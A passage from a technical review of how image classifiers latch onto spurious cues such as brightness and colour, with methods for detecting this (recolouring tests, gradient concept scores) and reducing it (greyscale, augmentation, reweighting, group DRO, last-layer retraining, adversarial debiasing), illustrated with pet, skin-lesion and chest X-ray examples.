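Nauta and colleagues also checked whether the editing itself caused the changes. Inpainting random areas of images without patches lowered accuracy on malignant lesions only from 90.2% to 87.0%. Painting skin over the places where they had inserted patches didn't reproduce the large drop either, so the patches had not just covered up important parts of the image. However, inserting patches also lowered the accuracy of a second classifier on malignant lesions, from 83.9% to 51.2%, even though it was trained on images with every patch removed and so couldn't have learned the shortcut.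 They suggest that this happened because the patches were unfamiliar to it. Some of the first classifier's errors may have a similar cause, so an audit should include a comparison with a classifier trained without the suspected shortcut where possible.

The risk is greatest for patients with cancer whose doctor photographs the lesion beside a calibration chart before knowing the diagnosis. The classifier would probably label the lesion benign, and treatment could come too late. A patient with a harmless lesion and no chart in the photo faces a smaller risk, such as an unnecessary biopsy.

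### Painting every test digit the same colour

With Colored MNIST, the recolouring test can show which colour leads to which error. Kim and colleagues coloured all the test digits around the mean colour of a single class, whatever the digit, and drew a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones. They repeated this for different colours. The following invented example has only three digits, with 100 images of each, all painted in the red that belonged to 0 in training:

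| True digit | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

A network that used only shape would have all its counts on the diagonal of the confusion matrix. One that used only colour would put all 300 images in the first column, which would look like a vertical stripe when plotted. This network uses both, so its matrix has a stripe and a faint diagonal. If the stripe moves to another column when the paint colour changes, colour is the cause, but if it stays, the network favours one class regardless of colour.

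Kim and colleagues found such stripes with their standard network. The matrices for the colours of 1 and 3 shared some stripes. These colours are similar, differing by only one step in one channel after conversion to eight levels. The stripes disappeared when the researchers used a network they had trained to discard colour.

They saw the same effect in photographs of pets. A network trained on bright dogs and dark cats tended to classify a dark animal as a cat, while one trained on dark dogs and bright cats tended to classify the same animal as a dog. Where retraining is practical, comparing two such networks on the same images is another way to reveal reliance on a cue without editing any pictures.

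### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

All these tests require suspecting a particular cue in advance. Without a suspected cue, a common approach is to draw a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. The map can reveal reliance on a coloured patch in the corner of an image. It is much less useful for brightness, because the brightness of a dog's fur and the dog's shape occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights the dog doesn't show which of the two the classifier used.

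Heat maps also miss evidence that comes from the absence of a feature. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that networks can use such evidence for a class. The ISIC classifier seems to do this, since removing the patch raised its malignancy score for 99.7% of the benign images, but a heat map of a malignant lesion can't highlight a missing patch. Hesse and colleagues propose computing the evidence for a class on images of other classes. Here, that means mapping the evidence for "malignant" on benign images, where the patch should show up as evidence against it.

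Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to make the smallest change that turns a "sick" X-ray into one that the classifier calls healthy. The difference between the two versions shows what the classifier used. They added a black dot to most of the X-rays of patients with pneumonia. When the classifier had standard training, the second network changed the dot and not the lungs. They also trained a detector for the dot and measured how much its output changed between the original and the edited image. The average change was 0.80 for standard training and 0.12 for a classifier trained with bias labels. With real medical devices such as pacemakers as the cue, the scores were 0.76 and 0.22. Inspecting the edited images doesn't require suspecting a particular cue in advance, but computing the score does, because it needs a detector trained for that cue.

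Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for the cue in the classifier's mistakes, because a disproportionate share of them are on bias-conflicting images. In the running example, if a classifier gets 99% of the bias-aligned images and 60% of the bias-conflicting images right, it makes 95 errors on the 9,500 aligned images and 200 on the 500 conflicting ones.

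The method needs correct classes for a held-out set but no bias labels, and it leaves the classifier unchanged. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Cut small patches from the images that the classifier assigns to the class, and record the network's internal activations for them.
2. Break these activations down into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts. One might respond to pale fur and another to pointed ears.
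3. For each misclassified image, compute the gradient, the direction in which the activations would have to move to reduce the error, and take one step that way.
4. Record which concepts switch on or off.

When a dark dog is misclassified as a cat, its shape is already that of a dog, so the step is likely to switch "pale fur" on. When a bright cat is misclassified as a dog, the step is likely to switch "pale fur" off. A concept's score is the average of two net shares: the share of dogs misclassified as cats for which the step switches the concept on, and the share of cats misclassified as dogs for which it switches the concept off. If these shares were 70% and 50%, the score would be 0.60.

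Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as a likely cue if it scores above 0.55. On Waterbirds, the concepts above this threshold responded mostly to the background, which is the known cue. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%, so the classifier did use the high-scoring concepts. On CelebA, where gender is the known cue for blond hair, the top concepts seemed to capture the length and shape of the hair and correlated only weakly with gender. The method also found the colour cue on Colored MNIST, although suppressing it had mixed results.

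The threshold is a rough guide. Vitry and colleagues chose it on data sets whose cue they already knew, and for networks without a colour bias they report only that no concept scored above 0.7. Such a network could still have concepts scoring between 0.55 and 0.7, which would be false alarms. The method also needs the classifier to make enough mistakes, and it works less well on cues spread across the image, which might include overall exposure. A concept it finds is best treated as a suspected bias and tested with the five steps above.

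Once the cue is known, a further question is how long the classifier keeps using it as an image passes through the network's layers. *Inference Dynamics* compares two runs of the same classifier, one on the original image and one on a copy without the cue. At a chosen layer, it replaces the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy and measures how much of the cue's effect on the prediction disappears:

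```
W = (score of original − score after replacement) / (score of original − score of copy)
```

W is near 1 if the replacement works as well as removing the cue from the image and near 0 if it has hardly any effect. In 86% to 93% of the cases, W fell to a low value and stayed there, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other locations. An auditor who inspects only the late layers at the cue's original location could therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the cue. The experiments used backgrounds and objects as cues. Brightness covers the whole image and has no separate location to replace, so changing the input is the more practical test.

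### Stained tissue and chest X-rays

Pathologists stain tissue to make its structures visible, and different stains have different colours. *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* (2026) tested whether a network can recognise the stain in 9,674 images of glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, from three hospitals. With four stains in roughly equal numbers, accuracy was close to 100%. The stain is therefore a plausible shortcut, but because the network's task was to recognise it, the result doesn't show that a classifier for kidney disease would rely on it. That also depends on how strongly stain and disease are correlated in the classifier's training data, which the third step measures. If they were strongly correlated, the patients most at risk of being misclassified would be those whose slides have a stain that is unusual for their disease.

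For X-ray exposure, *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to the fifth step. It simulated dose reductions of 50% and 75% on chest X-rays and compared the predictions before and after. In groups divided by sex or by the direction of the X-ray beam, the average change was only 0.002 to 0.015. That is reassuring for those models. However, a lower dose mainly adds noise, so the result may not carry over to changes in brightness or display settings.

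Grey levels can also carry information about the patient. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites earlier work in which a program predicted patients' race from the grey-level histogram alone, with no information about anatomy. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links the settings used to take an X-ray to race recognition and finds that mitigating their effect reduces bias in diagnosis. An audit of an X-ray classifier should therefore treat these settings as possible cues alongside brightness.

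Sutariya and Petersen tested what a disease classifier retains about race. They trained it on one collection of chest X-rays, froze its features and fitted a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.639 on images from the same collection and 0.623 on another. Equalising contrast in small regions of each image made almost no difference, so the remaining information about race probably did not depend on simple differences in local contrast. They caution that a network can encode race without using it for diagnosis.

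The harm to look for is underdiagnosis, a term *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* uses for cases where a classifier labels a sick patient healthy and the patient gets no treatment. Sutariya and Petersen report that earlier work found underdiagnosis more often for Black patients, but that such gaps tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

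## Removing the cue from the images before training

Once an audit has identified brightness or colour as the cue, the easiest remedy is to change the images and leave the training method as it is. The developer has to know the type of cue but needs no bias label for any image. (For cues that nobody suspects, some methods generate new images instead.) Some changes are fixed, so the program converts every image in the same way, both in training and in later use. Others are random, and the program normally applies them only during training, with new values each time it gives the network an image.

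### What each change removes

In the table below, g is a pixel's grey value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of g over the image, and F(g) is the share of the image's pixels that are no brighter than g.

| Fixed change | Formula | Variation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale conversion | g = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B | Differences in hue and saturation between colours with the same grey value |
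| Standardisation | z = (g − μ) / σ | Any change of overall brightness or contrast, from g to a·g + b with a > 0 |
| Histogram equalisation | q = F(g) | Any change that keeps the pixels in the same order from dark to light |

The greyscale weights differ from the luminance weights used in the audit because image software usually applies the greyscale weights to stored pixel values, which are not proportional to the amount of light. Standardisation works because changing g to a·g + b turns the mean into aμ + b and the standard deviation into aσ, so a and b cancel. The mean and standard deviation must be computed separately for each image. Many training programs use one fixed mean and standard deviation for all images, which leaves the brightness differences between them in place. Histogram equalisation also cancels uneven changes, such as lightening the shadows but not the highlights.

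The usual random changes are these, where h is a pixel's hue as an angle on the colour wheel, s its saturation, and b, c, k and δ are random numbers:

```
brightness and contrast:   x′ = c·b·x + (1 − c)·b·μ
hue:                       h′ = h + δ   (modulo 360°)
saturation:                s′ = k·s
```

The first line is equivalent to a formula in *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022), with b for brightness and c for contrast. Random changes make the cue vary within each class, so it predicts the class less reliably, but they don't remove it from any single image.

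### A pale dog and a dark cat on the same lawn

Suppose a dog has pale fur with the colour values (220, 190, 150), a cat has dark fur with the values (60, 45, 35), and each fills 30% of a picture whose background is a lawn with the values (90, 130, 70). The three fixed changes give:

| | Dog | Lawn behind dog | Cat | Lawn behind cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 194 | 111 | 48 | 111 |
| Greyscale, then standardised | 1.53 | −0.65 | −1.53 | 0.65 |
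| Greyscale, then equalised | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Greyscale removes the tint of the fur but leaves a brightness difference of 146 on a scale from 0 to 255. Standardisation removes how pale or dark the animal was, but not whether it was lighter or darker than its background. Any evenly coloured animal that fills 30% of an even background has a pixel value of 1.53 if it is lighter than the background and −1.53 if it is darker, so the network can still sort the animals this way. This rule is less reliable than the original, since a pale dog in fresh snow may be darker than its background. Equalisation also preserves this distinction.

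Standardisation works much better when the cue is exposure. Halving all the pixel values in the dog's picture leaves its standardised values at 1.53 and −0.65. To remove the fur's average brightness as well, a program would have to standardise the pixels inside the animal's outline separately, which requires an outline for every image.

### Greyscale on Dogs and Cats

Kim and colleagues converted the training and test images to greyscale for their two pet datasets, TB1 (bright dogs and dark cats) and TB2 (dark dogs and bright cats). They used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

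| Training set | Test set | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB1 | TB2 | 74.98% | 83.66% |
| TB1 | Competition images | 92.54% | 94.83% |
| TB2 | TB1 | 66.45% | 71.92% |
| TB2 | Competition images | 85.24% | 86.87% |

On the reversed sets, converting the images to greyscale eliminated about 35% of the errors in one direction and 16% in the other. This is a useful gain for one line of code, but Kim and colleagues' adversarial method, which needs colour labels, reached accuracies of 90.29% and 87.26%. They explain that the greyscale images still contain the bias in brightness. The improvement from greyscale probably comes from removing hue and saturation, which also differ between golden and black fur, for example.

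Kim and colleagues also note that the conversion discards a significant amount of information, which could account for some of the remaining errors. It is unlikely to account for most of them. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested networks on greyscale copies of several collections of everyday photographs, including one of cats and dogs, and found only minor losses. Training a greyscale network on equal numbers of all four groups would settle the question, but Kim and colleagues didn't do this.

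On Colored MNIST, by contrast, converting the images to greyscale worked about as well as the adversarial method. The digits were grey before the researchers coloured them, so the conversion loses nothing useful. It leaves a trace of the cue, because different colours have different grey values. For example, the teal of 1 becomes 90 and the blue of 3 becomes 108. But if Kim and colleagues varied each channel independently on a scale from 0 to 1, the grey values would have a standard deviation of roughly 24 even at the smallest variance within a class, so those of many digits would overlap.

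Standardisation could remove even this trace. If a digit has a single colour on a black background, the colour only multiplies all the grey values by the same factor, which standardisation cancels. In the pet photographs, the cue is the brightness of one region relative to another, so rescaling the whole image by a single factor cannot remove it.

### Equalising chest X-rays

Sutariya and Petersen tested a local form of histogram equalisation, which divides an X-ray into small tiles, equalises each one and blends the results. It limits the increase in contrast to avoid amplifying noise in nearly uniform areas. This left race about as predictable as before and hardly affected diagnosis, with an average AUC of 0.765 compared with 0.764 without it. On X-rays from another hospital, cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and the AUC for diagnosis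 only from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but the AUC for diagnosis fell to 0.696.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, equalised the grey levels of all their chest X-rays before training, but their networks could still detect patients' demographic attributes. At least some of the demographic information must have survived equalisation, so changing brightness alone is not enough to remove a cue of this kind. Randomly rotating, shearing, shrinking and warping the images made the attributes harder to detect and reduced the differences in error rate between racial groups by 5.45%, between age groups by 13.94% and between the sexes by 22.22%.

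### Degrading a cue and breaking its link with the class

A fainter cue can still be informative. Reducing the contrast of the two greyscale pictures around mid-grey to a quarter of its original level changes the fur values from 194 and 48 to about 145 and 108, but a threshold between the two values still separates dogs from cats perfectly.

Park and colleagues found that this distinction matters in practice. In their experiments with textures laid over photographs, one vision transformer scored about 89% on the training mix under two conditions. Its accuracy on conflicting images was 72.5% when a clear texture matched the object's class half the time, but 3.7% when a degraded texture always matched it. In a smaller test with four classes, they also gave every image a random set of colours. This made colour useless as a cue, but the texture's pattern could still identify the class. Accuracy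 on conflicting images was 82.6% when the texture was uninformative and 4.6% when it always matched the class.

Random brightness changes can fail to break the link between brightness and class if their range is too narrow. With a brightness factor between 0.5 and 1.5, the pale fur's grey value ranges from 97 to the maximum of 255, and the dark fur's from 24 to 72. These ranges don't overlap, so brightness still predicts the class perfectly. For the ranges to meet, the largest factor would have to be more than four times the smallest. Even then, the dog would usually stay lighter than the lawn, because the factor applies to the whole picture.

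Hue is easier to randomise because it is circular. If every hue in an image shifts by the same angle δ, and δ is equally likely to be any angle from 0° to 360°, each pixel's new hue is independent of its old one, and so of the class. However, the difference in hue between the animal and its background remains.

Another option is to borrow colours from other training images. *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) describes a method, Colorist, that does this with a probability of 30% each time, choosing the other image at random. In its simplest form, colour matching standardises each colour channel of the first image and then applies the mean and standard deviation of the second. Suppose the overall tint of a picture indicates its class 95% of the time, and both classes are equally common. A recoloured picture is equally likely to get its tint from either class, so the figure falls to

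```
0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%
```

Recolouring every picture would lower it to 50% and completely break the link between colour and class. In the paper's tests on clinical images, ordinary colour changes were not varied enough to cover the differences between tissue stains. These tests used images from unfamiliar sources, so they are only indirect evidence about a colour that predicts the class.

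*CAMEO* (2026) tests the idea more directly. It changes the backgrounds of images to other skin tones and trains a classifier for skin conditions on the results. On test images with swapped tones, accuracy fell by 0.021 on average over five runs, compared with 0.082 for a classifier trained on balanced data without the swaps. The test favours CAMEO because it uses the kind of change the classifier had seen in training. But a version trained with random background colours that were not skin tones did about as well on the swapped images (0.816, against 0.810 for CAMEO), which suggests the replacement colours don't have to be realistic, at least for this task. Park and colleagues found that a single pass through biased data undid most of the benefit, which suggests keeping such changes in place during any later training.

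### When recolouring destroys useful information

Removing colour lowers accuracy when colour helps to define the class. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, a standard ResNet50 kept 92.4% of its accuracy on greyscale copies of everyday photographs, while people kept 99.9%. A vision transformer kept 97.7%, although *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) gives 90.27% for a similar network. Burgert and colleagues chose mostly images that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence, which may explain part of the difference. The loss was substantial on most of their medical collections; the exception was a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. All these networks had learned from colour images, so retraining them on greyscale would probably reduce the loss.

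Zini and colleagues measured how much different random changes to images reduce classification accuracy. They trained a network without class labels to produce the same features for two altered copies of an image, then fitted a linear classifier to those features. They used small images (32 × 32 pixels) from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of everyday objects, and Flowers-102, which has 102 kinds of flower.

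| Random changes | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93% | 36.47% |
| Brightness and contrast | 31.78% | 41.96% |
| The same, plus hue and saturation | 41.96% | 36.96% |
| The same, plus occasional greyscale | 59.93% | 30.00% |

Once brightness and contrast vary, each further change to colour raises accuracy on everyday objects and lowers it on flowers. At 224 × 224 pixels, with a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy on flowers was 93.16% with the full set of changes. Zini and colleagues suggest that at this resolution shape and texture distinguish the flowers well enough without colour. The figures may not apply to standard training, in which the class labels can keep the network from discarding useful colour information.

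They also propose a milder change that imitates warm to cool light sources by multiplying the red, green and blue channels by different factors. It scored 42.75% on the small flower images, better than any row of the table, but 90.29% on the larger ones, about three points below the full set of changes. It suits cues that come from the lighting, such as a warm lamp in a dermatologist's office, because the relative colours of the skin and the rash stay realistic.

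A stronger example comes from robots that choose their movements from camera images and written instructions. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained one such system with random hue shifts of up to 180° in either direction and large changes in saturation and brightness. In one set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 89.8% of the time with colour images and 90.5% with greyscale ones, so it had learned to ignore colour. When the system was trained without these changes, its success rate fell from 89.4% with colour images to 10.0% with greyscale ones. Comparing a classifier's accuracy on colour and greyscale copies of the same images would show whether recolouring has worked.

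Training a real robot to ignore colour made it worse at picking the red or the blue of two otherwise identical balls. Random colour changes to the training images lowered its success rate from 78.8% to 48.8%, and about 90% of the failures came from grasping the wrong colour. When Watanabe and colleagues kept the hue fixed and varied only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, the robot succeeded in 95.0% of trials and also performed well under a coloured spotlight. A second system showed the same order, with success rates of 47.5% without random changes, 40.0% with them and 51.3% with hue fixed, but these differences are within the margin of error for 80 trials each.

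## Training with bias labels

Removing colour from images harms a classifier when colour helps to define the class, as it does for flowers or inflamed skin. A developer who has a bias label for every training image can leave the images unchanged and change the training instead. These methods are also the benchmark for label-free ones, which try to match their accuracy with less information.

### Giving rare groups more weight

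The simplest method multiplies the loss on each image by a weight. The rarer the image's class is among images with the same cue value, the larger the weight:

```
w = 1 / p(class | cue)
```

In the running example, 95% of the bright animals are dogs, so a bright dog gets a weight of 1/0.95 = 1.053 and a bright cat gets 1/0.05 = 20.

| Group | Images | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
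| Bright dogs | 4,750 | 1.053 | 5,000 |
| Dark dogs | 250 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Bright cats | 250 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Dark cats | 4,750 | 1.053 | 5,000 |

The brightness rule now gets only half of the total weight right, which is no better than guessing. The four groups have equal totals here because half of the animals are bright. If 8,000 were bright and 2,000 dark, each bright group would have a total weight of 8,000 and each dark group 2,000. Brightness would still not predict the class, but dark animals would count for less. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) divides by each group's share of the whole dataset, which makes the totals equal in every case. In the running example, this only doubles all the weights.

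Instead of weighting the loss, a program can sample images so that each group appears equally often, which has the same effect on average. It can also cut every group down to the size of the smallest. That would leave 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs, 250 from each group.

### Why the weights wear off

Weights matter when a classifier has to make errors somewhere, because they determine which errors cost most. A large network can fit all 10,000 images, so it doesn't have to choose. Once it fits an image well, the loss on that image is roughly e^(−m), where the margin m is the amount by which the score for the right class exceeds the score for the other. Multiplying by a weight gives

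```
w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))
```

A weight of 20 therefore acts like subtracting ln 20, or about 3, from the image's margin. This has a large effect while margins are small, but a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all its scores. The margins then grow without limit, and subtracting 3 from a margin of 100 hardly matters. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, for linear classifiers, the boundary approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest images of both classes. The weights do not affect where that boundary lies.

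In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether ordinary networks behave the same way. They trained networks on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. Early in training, the weights clearly influenced how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data no clear relationship remained. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images, compared with 78% for networks that had the same weights but different random starting parameters. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the random variation. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

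An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, restored some of the weights' influence because it stops the scores from growing freely. Byrd and Lipton object that this influence then depends on a setting unrelated to the weights. The penalty also may not always help, since *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found little difference between the final boundaries with and without it on artificial data that a straight line could separate.

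These experiments weighted classes and had no spurious cue. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, added one to a small artificial example that also had a core feature and 1,200 noise features. With standard training, the classifier used the cue for the majority examples and memorised the minority examples by their noise features. Cutting the groups to equal size made the classifier rely on the core feature. Reweighting the groups did too, but worst-group accuracy declined as training went on, so reweighting worked only with early stopping.

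### Group DRO

Inverse-frequency weights stay fixed, even if one small group turns out to be easy and another hard. Lim and colleagues' pet classifier, for instance, did far worse on bright cats than on dark dogs, although both groups were equally rare. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adapts the weights to the losses. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define its goal as minimising the average loss of whichever group is worst off:

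```
min over θ of   max over g of   average loss of network θ on group g
```

Switching abruptly from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so they give each group a weight q(g), with the weights adding up to 1, and adjust it gradually. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw an image from one of the groups and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η_q·ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
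3. Change the network's parameters in the direction that reduces ℓ, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

```
q(g) ← q(g) · exp(η_q · ℓ),   then divide every q by their sum
θ    ← θ − η_θ · q(g) · ∇ℓ
```

Suppose the loss is 0.1 on bright dogs and dark cats and 2.0 on dark dogs and bright cats, all four weights start at 0.25, and η_q is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates per group would lower the weight of each aligned group to 0.065 and raise that of each conflicting group to 0.435. In practice the losses on the conflicting groups fall as their weights grow, which slows the shift.

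Group DRO also has the same weakness as reweighting. When the network fits every training image, all the group losses are close to zero, so there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compared networks trained with the usual settings, a much stronger L2 penalty, or early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every image. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images.

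| Setting | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" concludes that group DRO doesn't help with the usual regularization settings. This is truer of CelebA than of Waterbirds, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points over standard training. A strong L2 penalty made standard training worse on the worst group. A network under that penalty can't fit every training example, and standard training gives up accuracy on the smallest groups because they contribute least to the average loss. Group DRO can't neglect those groups in this way because it minimizes the loss on whichever group is doing worst.

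Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a tuned constant. In the running example, the addition for dark dogs would be about 4.4 times that for bright dogs. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

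In their direct comparison, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 83.3% for drawing all groups equally often. They also show that fixed weights can't always replace group DRO. In their counterexample, a compromise solution has a loss of at most 0.6 on each of two data points, but any weighted average of the two losses is lowest at a solution that does very well on one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other. This can't happen when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, but a neural network's loss usually isn't convex.

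### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is linear: it multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. If the earlier layers have already extracted the shape of an animal along with its brightness, it may be enough to change those numbers. This is the idea behind Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, carry out in four steps:

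1. Train a network on the biased data in the standard way, without bias labels.
2. Take held-out images with bias labels and cut the groups to equal size.
3. Compute the network's features for these images and fit a new linear classifier to them. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the classifier's weights, sets many of them to zero.
4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

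A held-out set of 2,000 pet images in the same proportions as the running example has 50 dark dogs and 50 bright cats, so each balanced subset has 200 images. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO performs about as well but needs a bias label for every training image.

DFR can work only if the biased network still contains the core features. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds without any birds on atypical backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test images and 94% when the birds were on plain grey, so the networks could recognise the birds but were misled by the backgrounds. Much of that ability came from pretraining on ImageNet. Features from an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer, while a network trained on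 Waterbirds from scratch reached 53.9%. On CelebA, which has far more images, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining.

The most relevant test for colour trained a small network, without pretraining, on another version of Colored MNIST, with five classes of two digits each and five colours. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The same network reached 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated in training.

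| Aligned training images | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DFR | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

A network that got every image in its worst group wrong could therefore still supply features good enough for 77% to 80% accuracy. But the new last layer was trained on thousands of conflicting images, because the held-out set was a tenth of MNIST with colours assigned at random. The training set had fewer than 300 such images at 99.5% correlation.

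Success after retraining also doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature from the biased data. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked an easy digit, the cue, on top of a harder image that defined the class. They also trained a network on the digits alone. With a new last layer, this network classified the harder images with 92.1% accuracy when they were clothes and 61.4% when they were cars and trucks. It was about as accurate as a network trained on whole pictures in which the digit always matched the class. Features learned for one task can be useful for another, which may also explain some of the 77.3% accuracy on coloured digits.

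The new layer should preferably learn from images the network hasn't seen. On CelebA, fitting it to balanced training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%. Keeping the minority groups out of the first stage and using them only to fit the new layer raised this to 89.0%. The network had probably memorised the rare images when it had trained on them, so their features were no longer representative of new ones.

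In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to find out what group DRO changes inside a network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained each network's last layer with DFR, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%. Features from specialised methods beat standard ones by at most one or two points on any of the six data sets. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore seems to come from a better last layer. Architecture and pretraining affected the features more than the training method did. With a stronger pretrained network, standard training followed by DFR reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

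Medical images may be harder for DFR. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that DFR can raise worst-group accuracy, but the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. For instance, the L1 penalty can drop a feature that encodes only stain colour, but a linear layer can't easily remove colour from features that also encode tissue structure.

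### Learning Not to Learn

Kim and colleagues try to keep the cue out of the features altogether. Their method, Learning Not to Learn, trains three networks together:

- The feature extractor f turns an image into a list of features.
- The class predictor g predicts the class from the features.
- The cue predictor h predicts the cue, such as colour, from the same features.

The first two share the goal of classifying images correctly while keeping the mutual information between cue and features low:

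```
min over f, g of   class loss + λ · I(b(X); f(X))

I(b(X); f(X)) = H(b(X)) − H(b(X) | f(X))
```

The number λ sets the weight of the second goal. H(b(X)) is the uncertainty about the cue before anyone looks at the features, and H(b(X) | f(X)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The first is one bit in the running example and doesn't depend on the network, so training f can reduce the mutual information only by increasing the second. Nobody can compute H(b(X) | f(X)) exactly, so Kim and colleagues estimate it from the cue predictor's output. If h gives a picture a 95% chance of being bright, the estimate is 0.29 bits. If h gives it a 50% chance, the estimate is one bit and the penalty is at its lowest.

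The estimate is only useful if h is good at its task, so training works in two directions at once:

1. f computes the features, and g and h make their predictions.
2. g and f change so as to reduce the class loss.
3. h changes so as to predict the cue better.
4. f changes so as to make h's prediction worse. A *gradient reversal layer* between f and h does this. It passes the features forward unchanged, but on the way back it flips the sign of the gradient, the signal that tells each parameter which way to move.
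5. With h held fixed, f also changes so as to make h's output more uncertain.

Written as a single update for f, with η as the step size, μ as the strength of the reversal and H(h) as the uncertainty in h's output, this is

```
θ_f ← θ_f − η · ( ∇ class loss − μ · ∇ cue loss − λ · ∇ H(h) )
```

The fourth step alone could leave f with features that make h confidently wrong, calling every bright animal dark. Those features would still contain the brightness information, and h could recover it by swapping its answers. The fifth step therefore rewards uncertainty in h's predictions instead of error. Early in training, f and g use the cue. Then h learns to predict the cue from the features, and f gradually removes it. By the end h predicts the cue poorly, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the missing information and not to poor training of h. Training a new cue predictor on the finished features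 would be a good way to check this explanation.

The next table compares versions of the method on Dogs and Cats, where standard training scores 74.98% and 66.45%. The *confusion loss* is an older penalty that pushes the cue predictor's output towards equal probabilities.

| Method | TB1 to TB2 | TB2 to TB1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal alone | 83.56% | 78.13% |
| Confusion loss alone | 85.25% | 78.12% |
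| Confusion loss and gradient reversal | 89.37% | 86.10% |
| Learning Not to Learn without gradient reversal | 88.53% | 86.30% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 90.29% | 87.26% |

The full method eliminates 61% to 62% of the errors of standard training. The older penalty combined with gradient reversal comes within about one point of it, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the mutual-information formula. A program computed the colour labels, so nobody had to add them by hand.

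Every dog in TB1 is bright and every cat is dark, so features with no information about brightness couldn't classify the training images. The method therefore has to compromise, in a way that depends on λ and μ. It probably helped that the computed labels recorded colours in different parts of the picture, which the class determines much less strictly than it determines brightness.

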